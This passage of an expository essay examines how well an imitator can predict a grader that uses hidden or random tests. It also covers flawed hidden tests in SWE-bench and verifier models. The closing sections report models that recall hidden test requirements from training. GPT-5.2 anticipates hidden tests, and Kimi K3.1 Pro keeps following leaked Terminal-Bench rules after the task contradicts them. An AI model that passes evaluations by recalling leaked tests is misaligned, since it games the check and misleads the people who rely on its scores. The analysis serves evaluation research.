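The seed may also repeat in less obvious ways. If the grader uses the student's ID number as the seed, the same ten checks return every time that student submits. If it computes the seed from the text of the submission, two identical submissions always get the same verdict. The irreducible error is then zero, because x determines z, and an imitator that knows the formula can compute the list and predict every verdict. But with a good scrambling function, submissions that differ by one character get unrelated lists, so in practice the old verdicts help an imitator that doesn't know the formula no more than they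 would with independent draws.

A grader can also draw at random from a small, fixed pool. Suppose the course divides its 40 checks into four lists of ten and picks one list at random for each grading. A submission that fails two checks passes 75% of the time if both are on the same list, and 50% of the time if they are on different lists. The imitator can gradually learn which checks belong together and replace its general forecast of 55.8% with the correct figure for each submission. It still can't learn which list the grader will pick next. Its error rate on these submissions stays at 44.2% even after it learns the lists, because "fail" is never the more likely verdict.

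### Irreducible for whom?

Another objection is that "irreducible" error often disappears when the imitator is given more information. Suppose the imitator is given five of the ten checks the grader has just drawn. If a submission fails exactly one of the 40 checks, there is a 12.5% chance that this check is among the five, in which case the imitator can predict the failure with certainty. Otherwise the submission passes with probability 30/35, or 86%. The imitator's error rate on such submissions falls from 25% to 12.5%.

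The objection is right, and it belongs to a long-running dispute about two terms. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word. They describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but concede that the distinction is blurry. For example, two groups of data points that overlap on one measurement can separate completely when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the same point about adding features to x.

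Even the coin is a debatable example, because someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. The paper concludes that the two terms have a clear meaning only within a particular model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) agrees for many practical cases but makes an exception for fundamental physics, where some randomness is part of the theory. A grader's random draw is seldom of that kind. The drawn tests are usually stored in the computer's memory, and the imitator has no access to them.

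Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors that occur because an imitator is too simple. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, one school calls these errors irreducible because more data does not remove them. Another uses the word only for what no model could predict from the available inputs. An experiment in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* shows why the choice matters. When the true boundary between two classes was curved, a model that could draw only straight boundaries remained too uncertain however much data it received, but a larger neural network removed the excess uncertainty. If an imitator's error rate has stopped falling, the cause may therefore be a fresh secret or just the imitator's simplicity.

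Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss, such as how uncertain a model is, how much more data would help and how accurate its predictions are. They point out that the usual formula for epistemic uncertainty only estimates the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off.

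Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual formula for epistemic uncertainty can contradict the usual definition. In Young's example, inputs are of two kinds. All the training data is of the first kind, and its labels are coin flips. The label for the second kind always equals a hidden bit. Under the formula, all the uncertainty about this label is epistemic, yet more training data of the first kind does not reduce it, and a single labelled example of the second kind removes it. The same situation could arise if a grader had a shared rule for programs in one language and every past submission was in another. Young therefore distinguishes three cases: uncertainty that more of the same data removes, uncertainty that only data from elsewhere removes, and uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the hidden facts.

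*Subjective Risk Decomposition* reports that Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the old terms, on the grounds that "reducible" makes sense once one states what is allowed to change. The paper prefers to ask which resource would reduce the uncertainty. With a fresh secret, more old verdicts, a larger imitator and more computing power can improve the estimate of the pass probability, but they can't push the error rate below the floor. Seeing part of the secret before making the prediction can push it lower, but seeing it afterwards doesn't change the floor for later verdicts, because the grader will have drawn a new secret.

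### Clues in the submission

An imitator can learn the secret indirectly if the submission reveals it. The simplest case is a submission that contains a log of the tests the grader drew for it.

The clues can also be statistical. Suppose the grader draws its ten checks before students hand in their work, and students see the list. Each student's draft fails exactly one of the 40 checks, and students fix nine out of ten failures that are on their list. If a final submission still fails a check, that check is probably not on the list, because otherwise the student would probably have fixed it. Such submissions pass 97% of the time, compared with 75% if students hadn't seen the list. An imitator could learn this figure from old verdicts without seeing any list.

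Some hidden facts can be worked out from visible ones by reasoning alone. Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, considers data that records a program's inputs but not the steps it takes. Rules about those steps can't be learned from such data, because no example can contradict a wrong rule. But someone who has the program's code can work out the steps from the input. An imitator can likewise run a submitted program on many inputs to estimate how often it fails, which gives a better estimate of the probability that it passes. This doesn't reveal which inputs the grader will draw, provided the draw is independent of the program.

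### Tests that need no secrecy in advance

A grader can prevent leaks through the submission by drawing the tests after the work is handed in. No secret exists before then, so the grader can publish its whole method.

A well-known example is a check that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Someone submits a matrix C as the product of two known matrices A and B. If the matrices have 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check instead draws a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If C is right, the two results always agree.

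If C is wrong, the two results agree with probability at most one half. Any wrong entry of C is multiplied by an entry of r. Switching that entry of r between 0 and 1, with the rest of r fixed, changes the gap between the two results, so at most one of the two values can make the gap zero. With 20 independent lists, a wrong matrix passes with probability less than one in a million.

The timing of the draw is essential because a cheat who knew r in advance could put nonsense in every column of C that r multiplies by zero. If the grader draws r after receiving C, the cheat gains nothing from knowing everything else about the method. The grader can also publish r afterwards, as long as it draws a new one next time.

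Freivalds' check also shows that a fresh secret does not by itself make verdicts unpredictable. An imitator that can multiply matrices can work out whether C is right, and then predict the verdict of the 20-list check with an error rate below one in a million. Each random list exposes any wrong matrix at least half the time, so the verdict after 20 lists hardly depends on which ones were drawn. With random test inputs, the verdict can depend much more on the draw, because a faulty program may fail on only a few inputs.

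Manuel Blum extended this approach to programs in general, and Blum and Kannan (1995) developed it further in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A checker tests what a program does on one particular input. Under the definition in *Lecture 10*, course notes from UC Davis, the checker must always accept a program that is correct on all inputs, and must reject with overwhelming probability a program whose answer on the given input is wrong. Both requirements hold even if the checker's workings are public. The definition doesn't specify a verdict for a program that is right on this input but wrong on others. A checker may question the program about other, randomly chosen inputs, so its verdict on such a program can vary from run to run, and an imitator could make unavoidable errors in predicting it.

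### When one judge can reproduce another

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general account of when one agent can reproduce another's judgments. Mahran describes each agent by which inputs it can tell apart. If two inputs look identical to an agent, it must respond to both the same way. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

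Mahran proves that an agent at least as sharp as another can reproduce the other's behavior exactly. For any input, it can work out what the other agent would perceive and respond accordingly. A less sharp agent can't always reproduce a sharper one's behavior, because if two inputs look the same to it but have no acceptable response in common, it must get at least one of them wrong. For example, an agent that misreads every 8 as a 3 can't repeat back both numbers correctly. Mahran notes a precedent in David Blackwell's 1953 work on statistical experiments, in which adding noise can turn a more informative experiment into a less informative one, but not the reverse.

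This applies to graders if the secret z is treated as part of the input, as Mahran treats the random seed that a language model uses to choose its words. The grader sees both the submission x and the secret z, but the imitator sees only x. If a submission passes with one secret and fails with another, the two cases look identical to the imitator, so it must get one of them wrong. If every grading uses the same secret, inputs differ only in x. An imitator that sees all of x can then distinguish any two inputs that the grader can, so some function of x reproduces the grader's verdicts.

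Sharpness in this theorem concerns what an agent can tell apart, so a much more capable model is not sharper than a simple grader whose changing secret it cannot see. Mahran stresses that the theorem proves only that a suitable rule exists, and that the rule may be hard to find or compute. The theorem does not give the number of verdicts an imitator needs, which for shared secrets comes from results such as the Occam bound. The result about less sharp agents does not give an error rate, because calculating one requires the pass probability.

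Mahran calculates how well an imitator can do with one way around the limit, responding at random. Suppose the grader marks the same submission once with a secret that passes it and once with a secret that fails it, and the imitator predicts "pass" with probability λ each time. It gets both verdicts right with probability λ(1 − λ), which is at most 1 in 4. If the grader marks the submission five times with each secret, the chance of getting all ten verdicts right is at most 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024.

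## Secrets written for a single task, met on new tasks

With enough verdicts on one exercise, an imitator can learn the secret specific to it, such as its hidden tests, reference answer or scoring rubric. But those verdicts give the imitator no direct information about the next exercise's secret.

Suppose the programming course picks 10 of its 40 checks at random for each exercise and applies that list to every submission to the exercise. An imitator trained on a thousand exercises must then predict grades for a new one. For a submission that fails one check, its best prediction is "pass", which is wrong 25% of the time, the same error rate as if the grader redrew the list for every submission. Training on another thousand old exercises would not help, because each comes with its own list to learn.

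Unlike with fresh secrets, the errors cluster by exercise. An imitator that predicts "pass" for submissions that fail only check 7 will be wrong about all of them if check 7 is on the new exercise's list, and right about all of them if it isn't. Its error rate on 10,000 submissions to five new exercises may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on a sixth.

### What carries over from old tasks

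Real instructors have habits that an imitator can learn. Suppose instructors include each of ten favourite checks in 70% of exercises and each of the other thirty in 10%, which still averages ten checks per exercise. On a new exercise, the imitator predicts "fail" for a submission that fails only a favourite check, and is wrong 30% of the time. It predicts "pass" for a submission that fails only one of the other thirty, and is wrong 10% of the time. If submissions fail every check equally often, its overall error rate is 15%.

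| How instructors choose the checks | Lowest error rate on new exercises, for submissions that fail one check |
|---|---|
| The same ten in every exercise | 0% |
| Ten favourites in 70% of exercises, the rest in 10% | 15% |
| Every check in 25% of exercises | 25% |

A task-specific secret can therefore behave almost like a shared one or almost like a fresh one, depending on how much the secrets for different tasks have in common.

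To learn these habits, the imitator needs verdicts from many exercises. Suppose it has 20,000 verdicts and must estimate how often instructors use a check that appears in a quarter of all exercises. If the verdicts come from 20 exercises, they may reveal all 20 lists completely, but the estimate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. If they come from 1,000 exercises, the margin is about six points, even if only a fifth of those exercises reveal whether the check was used.

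### Incidental parameters

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott's 1948 paper *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* describes a similar problem in statistics. It distinguishes structural parameters, which affect all of the data, from incidental parameters, which each affect only a few observations. Collecting more data in the same way adds new incidental parameters rather than more observations of the old ones, so none of them can be estimated precisely.

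Their best-known example concerns a variance. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of n objects twice on the same scale. The true weights are incidental parameters, because each affects only two readings. The variance of the scale's errors, σ², is structural. The standard method of maximum likelihood chooses the weights and the variance that make the readings most probable. It estimates each weight as the average of its two readings, a and b, and the variance as

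(1/4n) × the sum of (a − b)² over all objects

The difference between two readings of the same object has a variance of 2σ², so this estimate approaches σ²/2, half the correct value, as n grows. The average of two readings is usually closer to them than the true weight is, so the scale looks more precise than it is. With m readings per object, the estimate approaches σ²(m − 1)/m, so the error shrinks only if the laboratory weighs each object more times.

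The same mistake can occur with graders. If an imitator closely fits the quirks of each old task's tests, its error rate on those tasks will be lower than on new ones. The laboratory can correct its variance estimate by doubling it, and a developer can estimate the imitator's error rate on new tasks by testing it on tasks left out of its training. But neither correction reveals the weight of an unweighed object or the hidden tests of an ungraded task.

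### Hidden tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has a separate secret for each task. Its tasks come from problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the problem report, called an issue, and the code from before the fix, then submits a set of code changes, called a patch. The grader runs tests on the patched code that the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that existing features still work.

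If an engineer could work out from the issue and the code what the hidden tests check, hiding them would hardly matter to an imitator. OpenAI tried to ensure this in 2024 when it created SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and a second team checked any problem they found. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked features that the task description didn't mention.

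One of the tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user had filed an issue saying that it ignored type hints, which are labels that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. If an agent fixes the problem without defining a function with that name, the tests stop with an import error before checking its fix.

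In another task, the developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function at once. The hidden tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it overstates how common such flaws are in the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a higher rate for a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It covered all 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had counted 27.4%, and human engineers 34.1%. In one task, the instructions specify a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two.

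Some of these broken tasks have the opposite fault, tests so weak that incomplete work passes. The human engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised edition, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) to address several kinds of fault. That figure includes tasks that needed only a repair, so it doesn't mean two thirds of the original verdicts were wrong.

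### Measuring how often tests go beyond the issue

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked specifically for tests that are too strict. They showed each task's description and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They asked the models to imagine competent developers who have read the task but not its tests, and to judge whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. Each model scored every task from 1 to 4, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if both scores were at least 3.

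In a check on 206 tasks that earlier human reviews or agents' results had shown to be either fine or too strict, the judges flagged 89% of the strict ones and 4% of the fine ones. On the full benchmarks, they flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public Pro tasks. On average, the 30 best public submissions to Verified solved 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Harder tasks had more flags, but difficulty does not fully explain this gap. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the others. A low success rate doesn't prove that the rejected patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu also changed the tests and regraded the patches.

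For this step, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of flagged tasks. It was instructed to change only requirements that the task description left open. The loosened tests still had to reject the original faulty code and accept both the developers' fix and the patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported problem, and 61% passed the loosened tests.

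Weaker tests let more patches through whether or not the originals were unfair, so the experiment needed a control. Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and forced the model to loosen one requirement in each. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of them and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had rejected them correctly.

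In a second control, the model received the same instructions for both groups, without the judges' comments, and could choose to change nothing. It left all 79 unflagged tasks unchanged and loosened 82 of the 108 flagged tasks that had failed patches to regrade. On regrading, 49% of the patches in the flagged group passed.

These controls make it likely that many flagged tests reject good work, but the exact share is uncertain. A patch that passes a loosened test may still be wrong. For example, one loosened test would accept a storage folder that the issue gives no reason to use. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its agreement with the flags is not independent evidence. Neither judge saw the project's code, where an existing convention might settle a detail that the issue leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be fine, so they could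 not measure how many of the Pro flags are false.

### Unfair tests and unpredictable verdicts

An unstated requirement can be unfair to an agent without making the verdict hard for an imitator to predict, because the imitator is given the finished patch and only has to work out whether it will pass the test.

Some unstated requirements are easy to guess. The judges flagged four of the 94 tasks they should have passed, because the tests required a specific choice, such as a fixed order for a list or the exact wording of an error message. Nearly all the top submissions passed those tests anyway, apparently because agents usually make the choice the tests require. An imitator that has learned the same conventions can predict those passes.

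Other requirements are so hard to guess that almost everyone fails. In one flagged task, users wanted the code-checking tool pylint to follow a common standard for where to store data instead of using its own hidden folder. The issue mentions the standard's data folder, but the hidden test requires its cache folder. None of the top 30 submissions passed the test, so predicting "fail" for all of them would have been right every time. All 30 passed the loosened test.

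An imitator that had never seen a verdict on the pylint task might well have predicted "pass" for patches that followed the issue. To predict the failures, it would need some sign that the test is strict or unusual. Its accuracy on a new task therefore depends on how well it can guess what the test's author did.

Suppose an issue leaves open which of two values a function should return, and the hidden test accepts only one. If developers choose the more conventional value 95% of the time, the imitator can predict the verdict from the value the patch returns and be wrong 5% of the time. If developers choose each value half the time, it will be wrong half the time.

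Suppose a test requires an exact error message and no wording has more than a 1% chance of being the right one. An agent will almost always fail, but an imitator that knows the test checks the wording can predict "fail" and be wrong at most 1% of the time. If only 30% of such tests check the wording and the imitator can't tell which, a patch with a sensible message passes about 70% of the time, and the imitator's error rate rises to about 30%. Not knowing how strict the tests are can therefore cause more errors than not knowing which arbitrary detail they require.

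### Predicting verdicts without the tests

Shum and colleagues' experiments with SWE-RM show how well a model can predict the results of tests it has never seen. SWE-RM is the imitator that chose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. It reads the full record of an attempt, including the patch, and answers whether the attempt solved the issue. The attempt's score is the probability SWE-RM gives to "yes".

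Shum and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 500 to 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, giving the imitator more attempts to choose from could make its choices worse, because a single wrongly high score is enough to put a bad attempt on top. Its choices improved with more examples up to about 25,000 and only slightly beyond that, although the scores of passing and failing attempts continued to separate more clearly.

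The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The final model's AUC was 0.75, 0.78 and 0.77 on attempts by three agents.

An AUC of 0.77 doesn't show that the imitator can usually tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one, because Shum and colleagues pooled the attempts at all 500 tasks. Nearly all of the pairs are therefore attempts at different tasks, and an imitator can do well on those just by recognising which tasks are easy. For example, a model that knows only which tasks Aggarwal and Hu flagged could give every attempt at a flagged task a low score and every other attempt a high one. Based on their averages for the top 30 submissions, and counting ties as half, its AUC would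 be about 0.77, although it can't distinguish any two attempts at the same task. These attempts are not the ones that SWE-RM scored, so the match with its result is a coincidence.

A plateau is what one would expect with task-specific secrets. The imitator learns what tests usually check, and after that only verdicts on the new task itself could reveal more. But any learning curve flattens as estimation error shrinks, so the plateau doesn't prove that hidden tests are the cause. There are several other possible explanations for SWE-RM's plateau:

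- Many of the 100,000 examples are attempts at the same tasks, and they come from only about 170 code repositories. More tasks might help where more attempts do not.
- The developers removed training tasks that no attempt had solved, because they suspected unfair tests. The imitator may have learned too little about strict tests as a result.
- The imitator may not see enough of each attempt. When Shum and colleagues increased the amount of text it could read eightfold, from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, the share of tasks solved by the chosen attempts rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

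The form of the training labels can matter too. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes models used to pick the best of eight attempts. A model trained only on whether attempts had succeeded picked a successful one 63.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a model also trained on rubric-based labels and 57.9% for random choice. Some of the first model's errors were therefore avoidable without access to the hidden information behind the verdicts.

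### Stronger predictors

Later imitators have done better, though their results are hard to compare. Hu and Chong trained theirs on about 119,000 attempts. Before training, the language model predicted "pass" for nearly every attempt on which it gave a usable answer, and was right 57% of the time. After training on explanations written by a stronger model, it was right 66% of the time. Further training, which rewarded it when its answer matched the test result, raised this to 78%.

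The final model recognised 85% of the passing attempts but only 64% of the failing ones. Hu and Chong suggest that failures are more varied and that their signs can be subtle. Unstated requirements would also make failures harder to recognise, since a patch that violates one can look correct to anyone who hasn't seen the tests. Hu and Chong split their data by issue, not by repository, so the model could have learned a project's testing habits from its other issues.

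A predictor can also be given part of the secret. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model that is given the developers' fix, but not the tests, and searches the project's code for evidence before it gives a score. Its AUC was 0.81 on attempts at Verified tasks and 0.72 on another benchmark. The best of the older trained models they compared it with scored 0.67 and 0.63. Even with the developers' fix, the model was far from predicting the verdicts perfectly.

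Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, report a higher AUC, 0.886, without access to the tests or the fix. In their method, an AI agent explores the project and writes a rubric for the task, and a second model scores each patch against it. However, the patches came from a fairly weak agent that passed only 22.6% of the time, and its failures may have been easier to spot. A language model also reviewed cases where a patch passed the tests but scored badly on the rubric. It judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or a special case.

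Selecting among attempts at the same task avoids the problem with pooled AUC, because knowing which tasks are easy doesn't help. Three groups tried this on SWE-bench Verified. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, selected among attempts by GPT-5.4 nano. Raghavendra and colleagues used attempts by two Qwen models. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The table compares the tasks solved by a single attempt, by the selected attempt, and by a perfect selector, which finds a passing attempt if there is one.

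| Attempts at each task | Single attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect selector | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| 16 by Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| 16 by Qwen3-Coder | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| 3, by different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The GPT-5.4 nano result leaves only 2.6 percentage points for a better selector to gain, although some of these models may have memorized Verified tasks during training. Picking a passing attempt is also easier than predicting every verdict, because if six of the eight attempts pass, the selector has to find only one of them.

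Generating more attempts does not by itself make a good one easier to recognise. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with an example in which exactly one of M answers is wrong and a hidden number determines which. The agent proposes each answer equally often, so nearly all its proposals are right when M is large. But a selector that knows nothing about the hidden number can't reliably tell a right answer from the wrong one, however many proposals it sees.

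Showing the selector more of the project can help. In an experiment with a fixed set of attempts by another Qwen model, Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the selector more information from the code repository, and the share of the gap it closed rose from 24% to 40%. When Raghavendra and colleagues had their rubrics written without access to the repository, the selected attempts solved 4.0 percentage points fewer tasks for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points fewer for Qwen3-Coder. The project's existing code therefore contained clues to what a correct fix should do, which could reduce some of the uncertainty about the hidden tests.

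## When the same task comes back

Hidden tests that nobody could have predicted when a task was new become learnable if the grader keeps using them.

### How errors shrink with reuse

A one-bit secret costs the imitator half an error on average, however often the grader reuses it. If each secret serves m gradings, the average error rate is therefore

0.5/m

which is 50% for m = 1, 5% for m = 10 and 0.5% for m = 100.

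An imitator needs more verdicts to learn a longer secret. In the course that picks 10 of its 40 checks at random for each exercise, suppose every submission fails exactly one check, with all 40 equally likely. The first time a submission fails a particular check, the imitator predicts "pass" and is wrong 25% of the time, but it then learns from the verdict whether that check is among the 10. Its average error rate is about 22% over the first 10 submissions to an exercise, 9% over the first 100 and 1% over the first 1,000.

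Tasks can also return at irregular intervals. If a grader picks each task at random from a pool of N tasks, the chance that the next one is new to the imitator after m gradings is

(1 − 1/N)^m

After 3,000 gradings from a pool of 1,000 tasks, the chance that the next task is new is about 5%. If each task has its own one-bit secret, the imitator's error rate on the next grading is then 2.5%. With a pool of 10,000 tasks, the next task would be new 74% of the time, and the error rate would be 37%.

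### Rotating tests, enlarging the pool or drawing afresh

Someone who wants to keep a grader unpredictable can replace its tests from time to time, write more tasks, or draw new tests for every grading. The table compares these options over 100,000 gradings, assuming that every secret is one bit and the imitator learns every verdict.

| How the grader gets its secrets | Secrets needed | Average error rate | Error rate over the last 1,000 gradings |
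|---|---|---|---|
| One secret for everything | 1 | 0.0005% | 0% |
| A new secret every 100 gradings | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A random task from a pool of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0% |
| A random task from a pool of 100,000 | 100,000 | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| A new secret for every grading | 100,000 | 50% | 50% |

Rotation and a pool of the same size cause the same number of errors, about 500, because the imitator makes half an error on average for each new secret. With a pool, nearly all of them come early, since the imitator has seen practically every task after 10,000 gradings, while rotation keeps causing errors at the same rate for as long as someone keeps writing tests. A pool therefore suits an evaluation that ends before the tasks start to repeat. To keep at least 80% of the tasks new to the imitator, the pool has to be about 4.5 times as large as the number of gradings.

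How often to rotate a secret depends on its length. Replacing a one-bit secret every ten gradings leaves the imitator with an error rate of 5%, compared with 50% when each grading uses a fresh secret. Replacing the course's list of ten checks equally often leaves 22%, close to the 25% for fresh lists. Hiding the schedule doesn't help in the one-bit case, because an imitator that doesn't know about a change keeps using the old bit, which is still right half the time, and its first mistake reveals the new one.

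Fresh secrets give the most protection, but each one needs a correct answer. Producing those answers is easy if a trusted program can compute them for any random input, and hard if each task is a bug in a large software project. *DéjàQ* (2026) takes an intermediate approach for training by automatically evolving new problems whose answers a program can still check.

The table assumes that the secrets are unrelated. If one person writes all 1,000 tests, the imitator can learn that person's habits and will make fewer than 500 errors. The table also assumes that every verdict becomes public, but an organizer can slow the leak by releasing fewer or vaguer results, as some leaderboards do.

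### Repeated attempts during training

Reinforcement learning produces many verdicts on the same task. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer draws a task from a pool, the model writes several answers, and a program scores each one. For code, the program usually runs a test suite. If a task comes up ten times and the model makes 16 attempts each time, training uses 160 verdicts from the same hidden tests.

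The model learns more from some of those verdicts than from others. GRPO, a common training method, weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 passes, that attempt gets a weight of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each pass when half the attempts pass. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. According to *EchoRL* (2026), groups in which every attempt passes become more common as training proceeds.

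A lucky guess at a hidden requirement can therefore have a large effect on the model, but only if the model makes one. Suppose a test requires a function name that the model writes once in a thousand attempts. The chance that at least one of 160 attempts uses it is only 15%, and if none does, the model can learn almost nothing about the name from the verdicts.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) measured memorization of individual items in reinforcement learning, using false facts that models had made up while answering training questions. Training substantially increased the models' recall of these facts, while the memorization score for facts held out of training was close to zero. Scores were generally higher for facts from harder questions, where fewer attempts had been correct, as one would expect if rare successes carry more weight. The models memorized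 their own output rather than the grader's answer key, but they could presumably memorize a correct guess about a hidden test in the same way.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text, leaves a clearer trace than reinforcement learning does. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared the two on a small model, Qwen2-7B. For reinforcement learning, 64 problems from a mathematics benchmark made up a tenth of the training prompts, and another 64 were left out. The trace distinguishing the two groups was far stronger after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed the probabilities the model assigned to the text, but the change was not specific to the problems used in training. A model could therefore have learned from a task's verdicts even if a standard test for memorized text detects nothing.

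### Evidence of recall on SWE-bench Verified

The strongest evidence that models learn hidden information about specific tasks comes from models that submit work, not from imitators. But a model that knows what a hidden test requires could use that knowledge equally well to predict the test's result.

OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only in Django, a framework for building websites. The task description doesn't explicitly specify this parameter. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter, placed it around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Django's release notes list the parameter under version 4.1.

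To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the developers' fix and the tests, so it might have revealed the answer. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the most serious cases. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, wrote out details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

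Some of these examples are less convincing than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the project Astropy that were public until the developers' fix deleted them. Quoting them proves that the model had read Astropy's code, but it doesn't prove that the model had seen the benchmark's solution.

The same procedure found much less on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

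### Guessing, inferring and recalling

A model can satisfy a hidden requirement in three main ways. It can guess a requirement that follows a common convention, infer one from the project's existing code (for example, from how similar functions are named), or recall one from training. OpenAI concedes that some models might come up with the name get_annotation, which another task's tests require, without having seen the fix.

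Only recall depends on earlier exposure to the secret, so guessing or inference would work just as well on a task that nobody had graded before. Researchers can distinguish recall, guessing and inference by changing the information available to the model.

| Change | Guessing | Inferring from the project | Recalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the project's code | still works | fails | still works |
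| Give only the task's identifier | fails | fails | can still work |
| Use a task written after training | still works | still works | fails |
| Edit the task to contradict the old requirement | follows the new task | follows the new task | may follow the old requirement |

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) repeated the same task in separate sessions. A model that recalls a solution should write the same one every time, while a model that works it out should vary. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each. On two Django tasks, all five patches were identical and closely matched the developers' fix. The model wrote them in about five seconds without analysis, compared with 17 to 21 seconds for the six tasks on which it reasoned first.

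However, identical answers can also mean there is only one obvious answer. One of the two Django fixes replaces one symbol in each of two lines, and any competent programmer might write it the same way five times. On another task, the five patches were nearly identical but looked little like the developers' fix. On the Astropy task that Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted from, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned its way to several different patches. Nine tasks are also too few to establish how reliable the method is.

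Comparing benchmark tasks with outside ones gives a rough measure of how much recall adds. Song cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the relevant file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for tasks from projects outside the benchmark. This suggests that guessing accounts for much of the SWE-bench result, although the outside projects may also have been less familiar or harder to guess.

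### Hidden rules from Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests coding agents on command-line tasks. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the benchmark's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions (summarized in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When a task file was edited to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

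*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated the experiment on 63 tasks, with one attempt at each. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its instructions or in anything it had read while working. It found them on nine tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and one (1.6%) for K3. With so few tasks, 14.3% is compatible with the original 23.3%. If the two models were equally likely to produce such rules, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

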